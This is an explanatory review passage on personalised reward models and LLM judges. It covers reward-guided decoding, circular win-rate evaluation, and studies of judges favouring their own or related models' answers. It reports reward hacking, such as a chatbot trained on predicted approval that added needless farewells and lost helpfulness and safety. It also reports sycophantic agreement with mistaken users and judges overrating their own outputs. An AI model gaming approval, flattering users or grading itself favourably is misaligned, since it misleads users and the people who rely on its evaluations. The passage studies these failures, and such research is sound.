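Suppose a title begins "A Study of", and the generator gives "Methods" a probability of 0.5 and "Tricks" 0.2, with logarithms of −0.69 and −1.61. This user's reward is 0.3 for "Methods" and 1.4 for "Tricks". When λ times the reward is added to each logarithm, "Tricks" scores higher at λ = 1 (−0.21 against −0.39), but "Methods" scores higher at λ = 0.5 (−0.54 against −0.91).

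Reward-guided decoding lets one generator serve everyone, whereas training a separate generator for each user would be far too expensive. Rezk and colleagues consider this method the only practical option for large numbers of users, and reject best-of-N as too slow.

Reward models usually learn from choices between complete answers, but the decoder needs scores for unfinished ones. A model that can pick the better of two titles may still be bad at choosing the fourth word of a title.

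### A short vector for each user

Few users make enough choices to train a whole reward model. Many methods therefore split the model into shared parameters, which they learn from everyone's choices, and a short list of numbers for each user. In the method of Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, the shared part gives each answer several scores, R₁ to R_B, and the user's vector w says how to weight them:

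r(x, y, u) = w₁R₁(x, y) + … + w_B R_B(x, y)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For example, one title might have shared scores of 2 and 0, and another might have 0 and 3. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would score the titles 1.8 and 0.3, while a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would score them 0.4 and 2.4. For a new user, LoRe keeps the shared part fixed and fits only the weights, which takes only a few of that user's choices.

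*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, which also uses a weighted sum. Each new user gets 10 to 20 questions, based on the pairs of answers for which PReF's prediction is least certain. PAL instead represents each user as an ideal point in a space of answers. It builds that point from a few shared prototypes and scores an answer by its distance from it. VPL trains a neural network to turn a user's past choices into a vector, which the reward model receives along with the answer.

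Bose and colleagues point out that researchers testing such methods can't ask the people in an old dataset what they think of newly generated answers, so the researchers usually rely on a learned judge.

### Titles that the authors wrote

Pref-LaMP, a benchmark Rezk and colleagues released in December 2025, scores responses without a learned judge. Like the PrLM experiments, it uses the LaMP task of writing a title for an academic abstract. Each abstract comes with its author's title, so researchers can use ROUGE-1 to measure how many words a generated title shares with the original.

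Training the reward models also required rejected titles. Rezk and colleagues first had an LLM write them, but very simple classifiers could identify these from traces of machine generation. A reward model could have reached high accuracy on such pairs by learning to recognise human writing, without learning anything about a particular author. They therefore took each rejected title from another researcher's paper with a similar abstract, so that people had written both titles in each pair.

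This solves one problem, but the rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often score it lower just because it doesn't fit the abstract, whoever the author is. That probably explains why a shared reward model with no information about users reached 85.0% pairwise accuracy, and why no personalised model did better. Accuracy on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned an author's taste. The comparison between generated and real titles doesn't have this flaw, although the reward models that steered the generated titles were trained on the flawed pairs.

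### What the reward models preferred

Rezk and colleagues trained the shared parameters on 485 researchers and tested the methods on another 126, with about 49 pairs each. For the self-judged win rate, each reward model compared the title it had steered with one the same generator wrote without guidance. The table shows the results for the largest generator, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters.

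| Method | Uses information about the user | Pairwise accuracy | Self-judged win rate | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | No | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| GenARM (designed to score tokens) | No | 83.9% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| LoRe, alternative training | Yes | 85.0% | 96.3% | 41.1 |
| Shared model, averaged over tokens | No | 84.7% | 84.4% | 38.9 |
| LoRe | Yes | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
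| Small network per user, averaged version | Yes | 67.3% | 69.9% | 45.9 |
| Small network per user | Yes | 65.3% | 61.5% | 45.6 |
| PReF | Yes | 51.5% | 55.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | Yes | 43.6% | 48.4% | 37.6 |
| No guidance | – | – | – | 45.5 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | – | – | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | – | 48.9 |

GenARM scored its own steered titles higher than the unguided ones almost every time, but the steered titles had slightly less in common with the authors' titles. Neither GenARM nor the shared model uses any information about the user, so personalisation does not explain the most extreme win rates. Most of the reward-guided methods score close to 46. The three that score much lower varied a lot between training runs, so they may have failed badly in only some runs.

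Rezk and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.19 to −0.03 between self-judged win rate and ROUGE-1 across the four generator sizes. The negative sign is probably not meaningful, because the correlations are slightly positive (0.03 to 0.22) when calculated from the nine methods' average results. With so few methods, those positive values are also compatible with no relationship. Either way, a developer could not have used the win rates to find the method whose titles were closest to the authors' own.

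Pairwise accuracy was no better a guide, with correlations of −0.15 to −0.11. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of 1,097 cases with diverse preferences, also suggests that high pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee good best-of-N selection. Even a method's ability to rank complete titles with the decoder's own scoring rule was not much of a guide to the quality of the titles it generated. The token-averaging version of the shared model was the best of the reward-guided methods at this ranking, but its titles were among the worst. Rezk and colleagues suggest that one badly scored token can spoil the rest of a title.

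A simpler explanation for why methods with very different accuracies produced equally good titles may be that λ was too small for the rewards to change the choice of token often. The ROUGE-1 scores of LoRe, the shared model and the averaged per-user network differ by at most 0.05 points at every generator size, and three reward models that influenced the wording would be unlikely to produce such similar scores. If λ was that small, the shared model's 99.9% win rate could largely reflect some general difference between ARGS output and unguided output, such as formatting. Rezk and colleagues don't report the value of λ, but running ARGS with λ = 0 would settle the question.

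### The shared model on PRISM

The shared reward model also beat every personalised one on PRISM, with an accuracy of 77.9% compared with 74.3% for PReF, the best of those. These figures come from one pair for each of 139 users, so the lead is about five pairs. On all the test pairs from these users, the shared model still came first, but its accuracy fell to 64.5% and PReF's to 62.7%.

PReF's earlier results on PRISM used simulated preferences. The method needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, but PRISM's participants each had their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini simulate 50 users for every pair. Rezk and colleagues used the participants' real choices. Success on the simulated data shows that PReF can predict what GPT-4o-mini chooses when simulating a user, which may be much easier than predicting what a real person chooses. Rezk and colleagues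 also had to modify PReF to score single answers, so their test is not an exact replication.

Vectors for individual users do seem to work when users differ in simple ways and there is plenty of data. On a summary dataset with two styles of user and 100 pairs per new user, LoRe reached 82.6% and PAL 87.0%, compared with 73.7% for the shared model. The new PRISM users had only 14.5 pairs on average and disagreed in far more varied ways.

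### Why a circular test can't reveal a wrong reward

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being good when people make it a target. Suppose one researcher's titles often contain a colon, but only when the paper introduces a named system.

1. The reward model learns from a few dozen of her titles and gives a higher score to any title with a colon.
2. Developers test it on more of her titles. Colons are common there too, so its accuracy looks good.
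3. The decoder then favours tokens that raise the score, and puts colons in titles where she would never use one.
4. The same reward model compares these titles with unguided ones. The steered titles have more colons, so they win.

The steered titles would win just as often whether she loved colons or hated them, because the last two steps don't depend on what she wants. The win rate shows only that the decoder raised the score. Changing the generator or testing more abstracts wouldn't help, because the reward model would make the same mistake each time.

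*Test-Time Personalization* gives a formula for best-of-N that shows how large the illusion can be. On average, the true value of the selected answer is about

μ + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N)

where μ is the candidates' average value to the user, σ is how much their values vary, c is a constant and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true values. The reward model's own scores follow the same formula with ρ = 1, since they correlate perfectly with themselves.

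If there are 30 candidates and both the scores and the true values follow a bell curve, the selected answer's score is about 2.0 standard deviations above average, however good the reward model is. The true value rises by 1.2 standard deviations if ρ is 0.6 and by 0.4 if ρ is 0.2, but falls by 0.4 if ρ is −0.2. In all three cases, the selected answer would win almost all of the reward model's own comparisons, as in the best-of-64 example in the first section.

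Negative correlations are common. In academic title writing, a shared reward model's scores correlated negatively with ROUGE for 46% of the abstracts, and the titles it selected were no better overall than titles selected at random. For reward models trained separately on each user, the correlation was negative for 37% of the abstracts.

The formula also treats ρ as fixed, which may be too optimistic. A system that searches harder for high scores is more likely to find unusual text that the reward model overrates. This is called reward over-optimisation. Past a certain point, the true value can fall while the score keeps rising. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) argues that personalised reward models are especially vulnerable because they learn from limited and often narrow feedback. This claim is plausible, but the Pref-LaMP win rates don't test it.

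### Titles, small models and other uses of a reward

Word overlap with a published title is a narrow measure of satisfaction, because an abstract can have many good titles and the author might prefer a generated one to her own. Rezk and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words. Retrieved examples again scored highest, at 72.2, against 70.8 for the best reward-guided method. But BERTScore measures similarity to the same title, so it has the same limitation. The title results are good evidence that the self-judged win rates are misleading, but much weaker evidence of which method authors would like best.

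Retrieved examples may also help in ways besides conveying the author's taste. As in the PrLM experiments, they may mainly show the generator what the task is, and they may contain technical terms that recur in the author's work. A system could use both examples and reward guidance, but the experiments didn't test the combination.

The reward models were also very small, with half a billion parameters each, while the generators ranged from half a billion to 7 billion. With the two smaller generators, the best reward-guided methods beat retrieved examples, by 41.4 to 40.0 and 45.5 to 44.0. With the two larger ones, retrieved examples scored higher. Rezk and colleagues conclude that reward guidance becomes counterproductive as generators improve. But at every generator size, the best reward-guided titles were still slightly closer to the authors' own than unguided titles were. The reward models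 also stayed the same size throughout, and a larger one might do better with a large generator.

A reward model can also be used to choose among complete responses instead of guiding decoding. *Test-Time Personalization* generated 30 candidates and chose the one scored highest by a reward model trained for that user. Each reward model also learns how uncertain its predictions are, so that examples it can't predict have less influence on training. Across five writing tasks, this method closed 51% to 84% of the gap between choosing at random and choosing the candidate with the highest ROUGE score. The reward models were trained on ROUGE scores, and the users were the 20 or 30 in each dataset with the longest histories. The result therefore shows that a reward model can find text that resembles a user's writing, given enough data and direct training for that purpose.

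Evidence from people is also encouraging. Shenfeld and colleagues used PReF to adapt GPT-4o to real users, and the adapted answers won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default answers. I think the advice to use retrieved examples with larger generators is well supported for titles, but the broader claim that current methods fail to turn preferences into better text is too strong.

### What optimising for approval costs

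A reward model can also predict approval correctly and still make answers worse, because people sometimes approve of answers that don't help them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* on Meta's chatbot, where users put a heart on about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, weighting the predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed.

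| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in real hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The changes in hearts come from a live experiment with at least a million prompts per version. The 28% increase is clear, while the 95% interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, which users rarely give a heart.

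The farewells are an example of Goodhart's law. Messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, probably because people tend to give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes repeatedly. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The usual checks had given little warning. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. But developers had not trained any of those versions to maximise the score, so the correlation showed only how well the score predicted hearts before it became a training target. Real hearts still increased after it became one. The larger problem was that hearts are a poor measure of how useful an answer is.

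The reward model pooled everyone's hearts, so it wasn't personalised, and the helpfulness and safety scores came from other reward models. The 16% drop is therefore one learned judge's estimate of the harm rather than a count of worse answers.

Approval can also conflict with accuracy when the user is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or wrongly challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

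Best-of-N then makes the bias worse. If 30% of a generator's replies agree with the user and the reward model ranks all of these above the rest, best-of-4 picks an agreeing reply 76% of the time. If it ranks them all below the rest, best-of-4 picks one less than 1% of the time. Real reward models are less consistent, but measured agreement still rose with N on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others.

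Written criteria can have a similar effect, though apparently a smaller one. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with an LLM judge whose criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness. After training, the model agreed with users inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria emphasised the opposite values and 37.9% with neutral criteria. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to encourage agreement, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, a system like P-GenRM or P-Check could easily write such criteria for a user who seems to want encouragement.

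Learning from each user's own choices might worsen this bias towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, since someone with a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that confirms it. Personalised reward models often learn from such judgements.

The evidence on this is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, with a dataset in which crowd workers imagined they had written the requests. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for the more agreeable answer was much stronger on Chatbot Arena (a margin of 23 points compared with 3). Across all types of claim, however, it was slightly weaker (9 points compared with 11). The datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them,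 so a proper test would have both the people who asked and others judge the same answers.

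## When the model that writes and the model that judges are related

In the Pref-LaMP experiments, the same reward model guided the generation of the titles and graded them. A judge can also overrate text that nobody has optimised for its scores, because it wrote the text or is related to the model that did. The relation can take four forms.

| Relation of the writer to the judge | Example | Name of the resulting bias |
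|---|---|---|
| The same model | GPT-4o grades its own answers | Self-preference |
| Trained on the judge's output | GPT-4o grades a small model that learned from GPT-4o's answers | Preference leakage |
| Same series | Qwen 2.5 72B grades the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B | Family preference |
| Similar in behaviour only | A judge grades another developer's model that happens to write and reason like it | No settled name |

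These relations often overlap, since models in one series usually share training data, and developers train small models on the answers of larger ones. Similar behaviour can also bias a judge towards a model from a different developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Goel and others in which judges favoured models that behaved like them.

None of the experiments in this section gave the judge a user profile, so applying their results to personalised grading is an inference. It seems reasonable because two of the studies found more favouritism where quality is a matter of taste. But a profile gives the judge more information to base its score on, so the size of the bias could easily be different. Being related to the writer also matters only if the judge is closer to one answer than to the other. Gemini is not closer to either answer in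 Personalized RewardBench, because it wrote both.

### Why a judge might favour a relative

Familiarity is one proposed cause of a judge's preference for answers written by itself or a closely related model. These answers tend to be more predictable to the judge, as measured by its token probabilities, and the judge may rate them higher for that reason even when they are no better. The best test would be to rewrite answers to make them more or less predictable without changing their quality, and see whether the verdicts change.

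Shared training data can give two models the same habits, such as opening with a summary or overusing lists. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on text from different sources. If the data matter, each judge should prefer the copy trained on its own text.

A standard that related models share is harder to call a bias, because it may be correct. For example, two related models may both rate a medical answer as incomplete if it lacks a warning about side effects. Testing whether such a standard is a bias requires evidence of quality from outside the model family, such as human judgments or questions with checkable answers.

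The three causes are difficult to separate completely, because training data also shape what a model finds predictable and what it considers good.

### Preference leakage: judging one's own students

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training data directly in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 questions, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, so that the three "students" differed only in their teacher. They did this with both Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, using versions that had not yet been trained on another chatbot's answers to follow instructions.

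The teachers then acted as judges. They compared the students' answers to questions from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). The leakage score measures how differently two judges, i and j, see the same contest between their students:

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to i's student, and AVG(i, j) is the average of that student's win rates from the two judges.

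In the AlpacaEval contest between the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1% and Gemini gave that student 36.8%, so GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

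Both judges saw the same answers, so the score stays at zero if they agree, even when one student is much better. When the students are about evenly matched, the score is close to the gap between the two judges in percentage points, which is 18.3 here. The score therefore can't show which judge is biased, since it would be the same if GPT-4o were perfectly fair and only Gemini favoured its student.

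The results suggest that Gemini was the main source of the disagreement. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores with Mistral and Qwen students were 23.6% and 27.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% and 21.9% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% and 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. If GPT-4o and Llama had each favoured their own student, they would have disagreed about which was better. Either neither was strongly biased, or they behave so similarly that each rated the other's student as highly as its own. In a check against human verdicts on 100 questions, Gemini showed the strongest bias towards its students and Llama the weakest.

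### How the score depends on the relation

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data. The scores in the table are averaged over the two benchmarks and come from Mistral 7B students in contests between the GPT and Gemini sides.

| Relation of the data's writer to the judge | Writers of the training data | Judges | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
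| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same questions reused | Mistral students of the two judges | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, different questions | Mistral students of the two judges | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.3% |
| Same series | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
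| Same developer, different series | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |

The 19.3% figure therefore involves two rounds of training. One Mistral model was trained on GPT-4o's answers, a second was trained on the first model's answers, and GPT-4o judged the second. The Gemini side followed the same steps. The preference remained almost as strong even though the second model was not trained on any text written by GPT-4o. The slightly higher score with different questions could easily be chance.

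The judges behind the 2.8% figure still came from the same developers as the writers, so it is not a baseline for unrelated models. It may also understate the effect of a distant relation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges. A judge that often guesses gives both students about half the wins, which pushes the score towards zero however the models are related.

The judges' preference for their own students' answers doesn't seem to depend on being able to identify them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to pick out their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. The answers did contain traces of which student wrote them, because a small classifier trained on the answers could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time.

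Part of the effect comes from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered it by almost the same amount, and changing the wording lowered it a little less. For Llama and Gemini, removing style or formatting lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. However, rewriting also makes the two students' answers more alike, so it may have removed some honest differences of opinion.

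The score also depends on the type of training. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from, and to −2.7% when the student only saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt. Learning from choices is closer to how a generator learns from a reward model, so leakage may be a smaller problem for reward models than for training on the judge's own text. But when Li and colleagues diluted the teacher's text with other data, the score fell gradually as the teacher's share shrank, and no amount of the teacher's text was clearly safe.

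Leakage was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on writing and programming. Simple remedies did little to reduce it. In human-labelled comparisons involving GPT-4's students, Li and colleagues took the rate at which the judge wrongly favoured the students and subtracted the rate at which it wrongly ruled against them. The difference was 17.8 points, and 18.3 after they told the judge to be impartial. It fell to 7.3 when they corrected the verdicts using the judge's measured bias on similar cases.

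### Separating family preference from quality

A judge may rate its relative's answers highly because they are better. Awuni and colleagues show how much this can distort a measure of bias. They used four families of freely downloadable models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 questions, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. If a judge changed its choice when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. They report that no judge graded its own answers, so self-preference in the strict sense played no part.

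The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 percentage points more of the available support than the other three judges did. Qwen's answers got 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its average support for the others suggests a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge (62.0% against 46.0%) and none for the Yi judge (49.7% against 50.1%). That comparison is misleading because the other three judges also scored Qwen's answers high and Yi's low.

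Awuni and colleagues write the support that judge j gives to family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

where b(c) is how good the family's answers are in the eyes of all the judges, and γ(j, c) is what this particular judge adds or subtracts. Comparing the families within one judge's verdicts mixes b with γ. That measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall strength, so it mostly showed whose answers were best. Comparing different judges' verdicts on one family removes b.

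| Family | Extra support from its own judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4 points | 5.6 to 11.1 |
| Yi | 7.6 points | 5.0 to 10.3 |
| Qwen | 7.6 points | 5.0 to 10.2 |
| Llama | 3.4 points | 0.7 to 6.0 |
| Average | 6.7 points | 5.3 to 8.4 |

These figures slightly overstate how far a judge departs from neutrality. A Gemma judge that favours Gemma necessarily gives Qwen less support, so Qwen's 7.6 points partly reflect other judges favouring their own families. On average, judges gave their own family 55.1% support, about five points more than neutral judges would have given.

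Human labels provide a check on quality that is independent of the judges. Two researchers labelled 400 pairs and agreed on 266, of which 248 could be matched to the judges' verdicts. If judges favoured related models because those models' answers were better in ways that people also notice, accounting for the human label should have reduced the estimated family effect. The estimate barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382 on the log-odds scale. Because the researchers' agreement was limited, their labels could have missed smaller differences in quality.

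Awuni and colleagues also tested the familiarity explanation by measuring how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. Each token of a related model's text was about twice as probable as a token from another family. When they added this measure to the statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. This is consistent with familiarity causing much of the preference but doesn't prove it. Shared training could make an answer both more predictable and closer to the judge's standards, and the researchers didn't vary predictability while keeping quality fixed.

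The estimate of 6.7 points depends on the method. The judges changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the responses changed, and counting these pairs as ties hides any family preference in them. Among the remaining pairs the estimate was 21.1 points, but a disproportionate share of those pairs came from the Qwen judge, which was the most consistent. Removing that judge from the full analysis lowered the average to 3.7 points. All 72 variations that Awuni and colleagues tried gave a positive result, from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

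### Eight models rank their own medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference in much newer models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one.

The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven judges minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2. Across all questions and judges, the bias averaged +1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26).

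| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Extra points for its own answer (0–5 scale) | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
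| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The three measures often disagree. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers below most of the others, but still higher than the other judges ranked them. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers fewer points than other judges did, yet almost always ranked them near the top, so it probably gives low scores in general. Comparing raw scores across judges is therefore a poor way to measure self-preference.

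Rank bias can also understate how much a judge favours its own answers when other judges already rank them highly. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one position, and its bias of 0.97 is close to that limit. Opus may be as partial to its own answers as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers had more room to rise.

Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which judges were right about any particular answer. But it does show that the judges overrated their own answers overall. In a single correct ranking, the eight judges' answers would have an average position of 4.5. The judges placed their own answers at 3.4 on average, so they must have overrated them by about one position. This assumes there is one correct ranking, which may not be true for medical advice in general but would be true for personalised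 answers, where the correct ranking is the user's own.

Family preference appears to be nearly as strong as self-preference. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say this figure can't separate the two preferences, because it includes each model's ranking of its own answer. But their two averages allow a rough calculation. If all judges and answers count equally, the averages imply that models ranked their own answers about 1.4 positions higher than judges from other families did, and their sibling's answers about 1.2 positions higher. Replacing a judge with another model from the same developer would then remove little of the bias.

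Ansari and colleagues ran two further tests that help narrow down the cause. In the first, they removed the five grading criteria and asked only for an overall ranking of 100 sets of answers. The bias was +1.26, so the criteria neither caused nor prevented it. In the second, on 200 questions, they told the judges who had written each answer. The bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, which is more evidence that judges respond to features of the text and don't need to know its author.

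The bias was smaller in a second task, where the models played doctors in 200 simulated consultations. It averaged between +0.53 and +0.62 positions, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

### Smaller effects and contrary results

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human choices on all 2,205 of their pairs of answers, in seven languages, which gives a firmer basis for comparison. They tested whether twelve judges favoured related models more than the annotators and unrelated judges did. In nine of twelve combinations of judge and related model, the judge did, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The preference was largest for overall quality and naturalness, and smallest for safety.

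The relation has exceptions, so it is an unreliable guide to any one judge. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B was 3.2 points harsher on its own answers. Only one person labelled each pair, although another checked the label, so some of these differences may reflect individual annotators' tastes.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found no family effect. Three models answered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. For each judge, the researchers measured how far its score for one answer departed from its average for the three. They then subtracted the same figure for human raters and the average figure for judges from other families. The remainder was at most 0.035 standard deviations in either direction, with p-values between 0.58 and 0.95.

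This is a careful control, and its result conflicts with the medical study. In the simulated consultations, Ansari and colleagues found that models scored their own work 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations higher than other judges did, once all scores were on a common scale. Judging by the p-values, Mukherjee and colleagues would probably have detected an effect of that size for two of the three families, but could have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

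The tasks may explain the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues' judges scored one answer at a time on a three-point scale, while Ansari and colleagues' judges saw all the answers side by side. The health scores also correlated only weakly with human scores, at 0.09 on average. If the judges could barely tell good answers from bad ones in these languages, they may also have missed the features that would lead them to favour a related model's text.

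Two other studies used judges from several model families but give less detail about bias. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 judges compare feedback written by Gemini and by smaller models from the judges' own three series. They describe the family preferences as minor. This needn't contradict Awuni and colleagues, who studied the same generations of these models, because a bias of three to eight points rarely changes the result when one system is much better than another.

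*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots respond safely to requests that could put children at risk, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate of the seven models tested, at 58.0%, even though it was also a judge. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest, at 2.3%. These rates don't show whether the judges favoured related models, because the Claude models may simply have been safer. Judges would probably also favour their own model family less here than in most grading, because whether an answer helps someone harm a child is less a matter of taste.

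The evidence for family preference is fairly strong when judges compare open-ended answers of similar quality, but weak when they score single answers. The size of the preference in a particular judge is hard to predict without measuring it.

### What a panel of judges removes

A panel of judges from different families can cancel out some of this bias. Suppose judges from families A, B and C each add six points to their own family's win rate. When an answer from A is compared with one from B, the A and B judges' biases cancel out and the C judge is neutral. But when an answer from A is compared with one from family D, which has no judge on the panel, only the A judge is biased, and A gains two points on average. That could be enough for a small developer's model to lose a close comparison.

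The judges also need similar influence. In CAREBench, Claude's score has a weight of 70%, GPT's 25% and Gemini's 5%. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose these weights to best match human labels, and the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other. An answer fails if the weighted score reaches 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. If Claude gives a 2, the answer fails even if both other judges give it the best possible score of 1. If Claude gives a 1, GPT normally has to give at least a 4 for the answer to fail. The panel has judges from three developers, but Claude decides most cases, so the panel offers little protection against Claude favouring related models.

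Awuni and colleagues measured how much the choice of judges affects results. A panel with one judge related to one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference explains only part of this difference, because changing the panel also changes its other errors. The Gemma judge alone differed from the four-family panel in 58.3% of comparisons, largely because it tended to pick whichever answer came first.

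### What remains when judges share an error

A panel can't correct a mistake that all its judges make. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging n judges reduces random error only as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges would. With ρ = 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two.

Judges share many errors. The five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study agreed with each other more than with people. When one was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. Their majority vote was no better than the best single judge. Models from the same family agreed barely more than models from different families, so choosing judges from different developers would not have made their errors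 much more independent.

Majority voting can still help. Stahl and colleagues found that the vote of their three judges matched human ratings of story feedback better than any single judge or any other combination they tried. A vote is most useful when the judges are about equally good and make different mistakes.

Mukherjee and colleagues estimated how far averaging could go. They used answers in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people and five LLM judges. They compared the judges' average score, and separately one person's score, with the average of the other two people. They report the results as angles, which convert to approximately these correlations:

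| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Natural, grammatical language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Unsupported claims | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Two judges together did better than one person on task quality, which raters could check against the instructions. On the other two criteria, Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of these judges would match a single person. That conclusion is fragile, because the remaining gaps are only 0.01 to 0.03 and rest on an extrapolation from five judges. But the comparison favours the panel, since averaging removes most of the judges' random errors and none of the single person's. Five judges already gave most of the benefit of averaging, and the remaining gap between the panel and human raters comes mainly from errors the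 judges share.

In personalised grading, all the judges on a panel usually receive the same profile, which gives them another way to make the same mistake. If the profile says that a user wants short answers but she wants detail on this question, judges from five developers may all choose the short answer. They would also err together if they all rewarded answers for mentioning facts about the user, whether or not she found that helpful.

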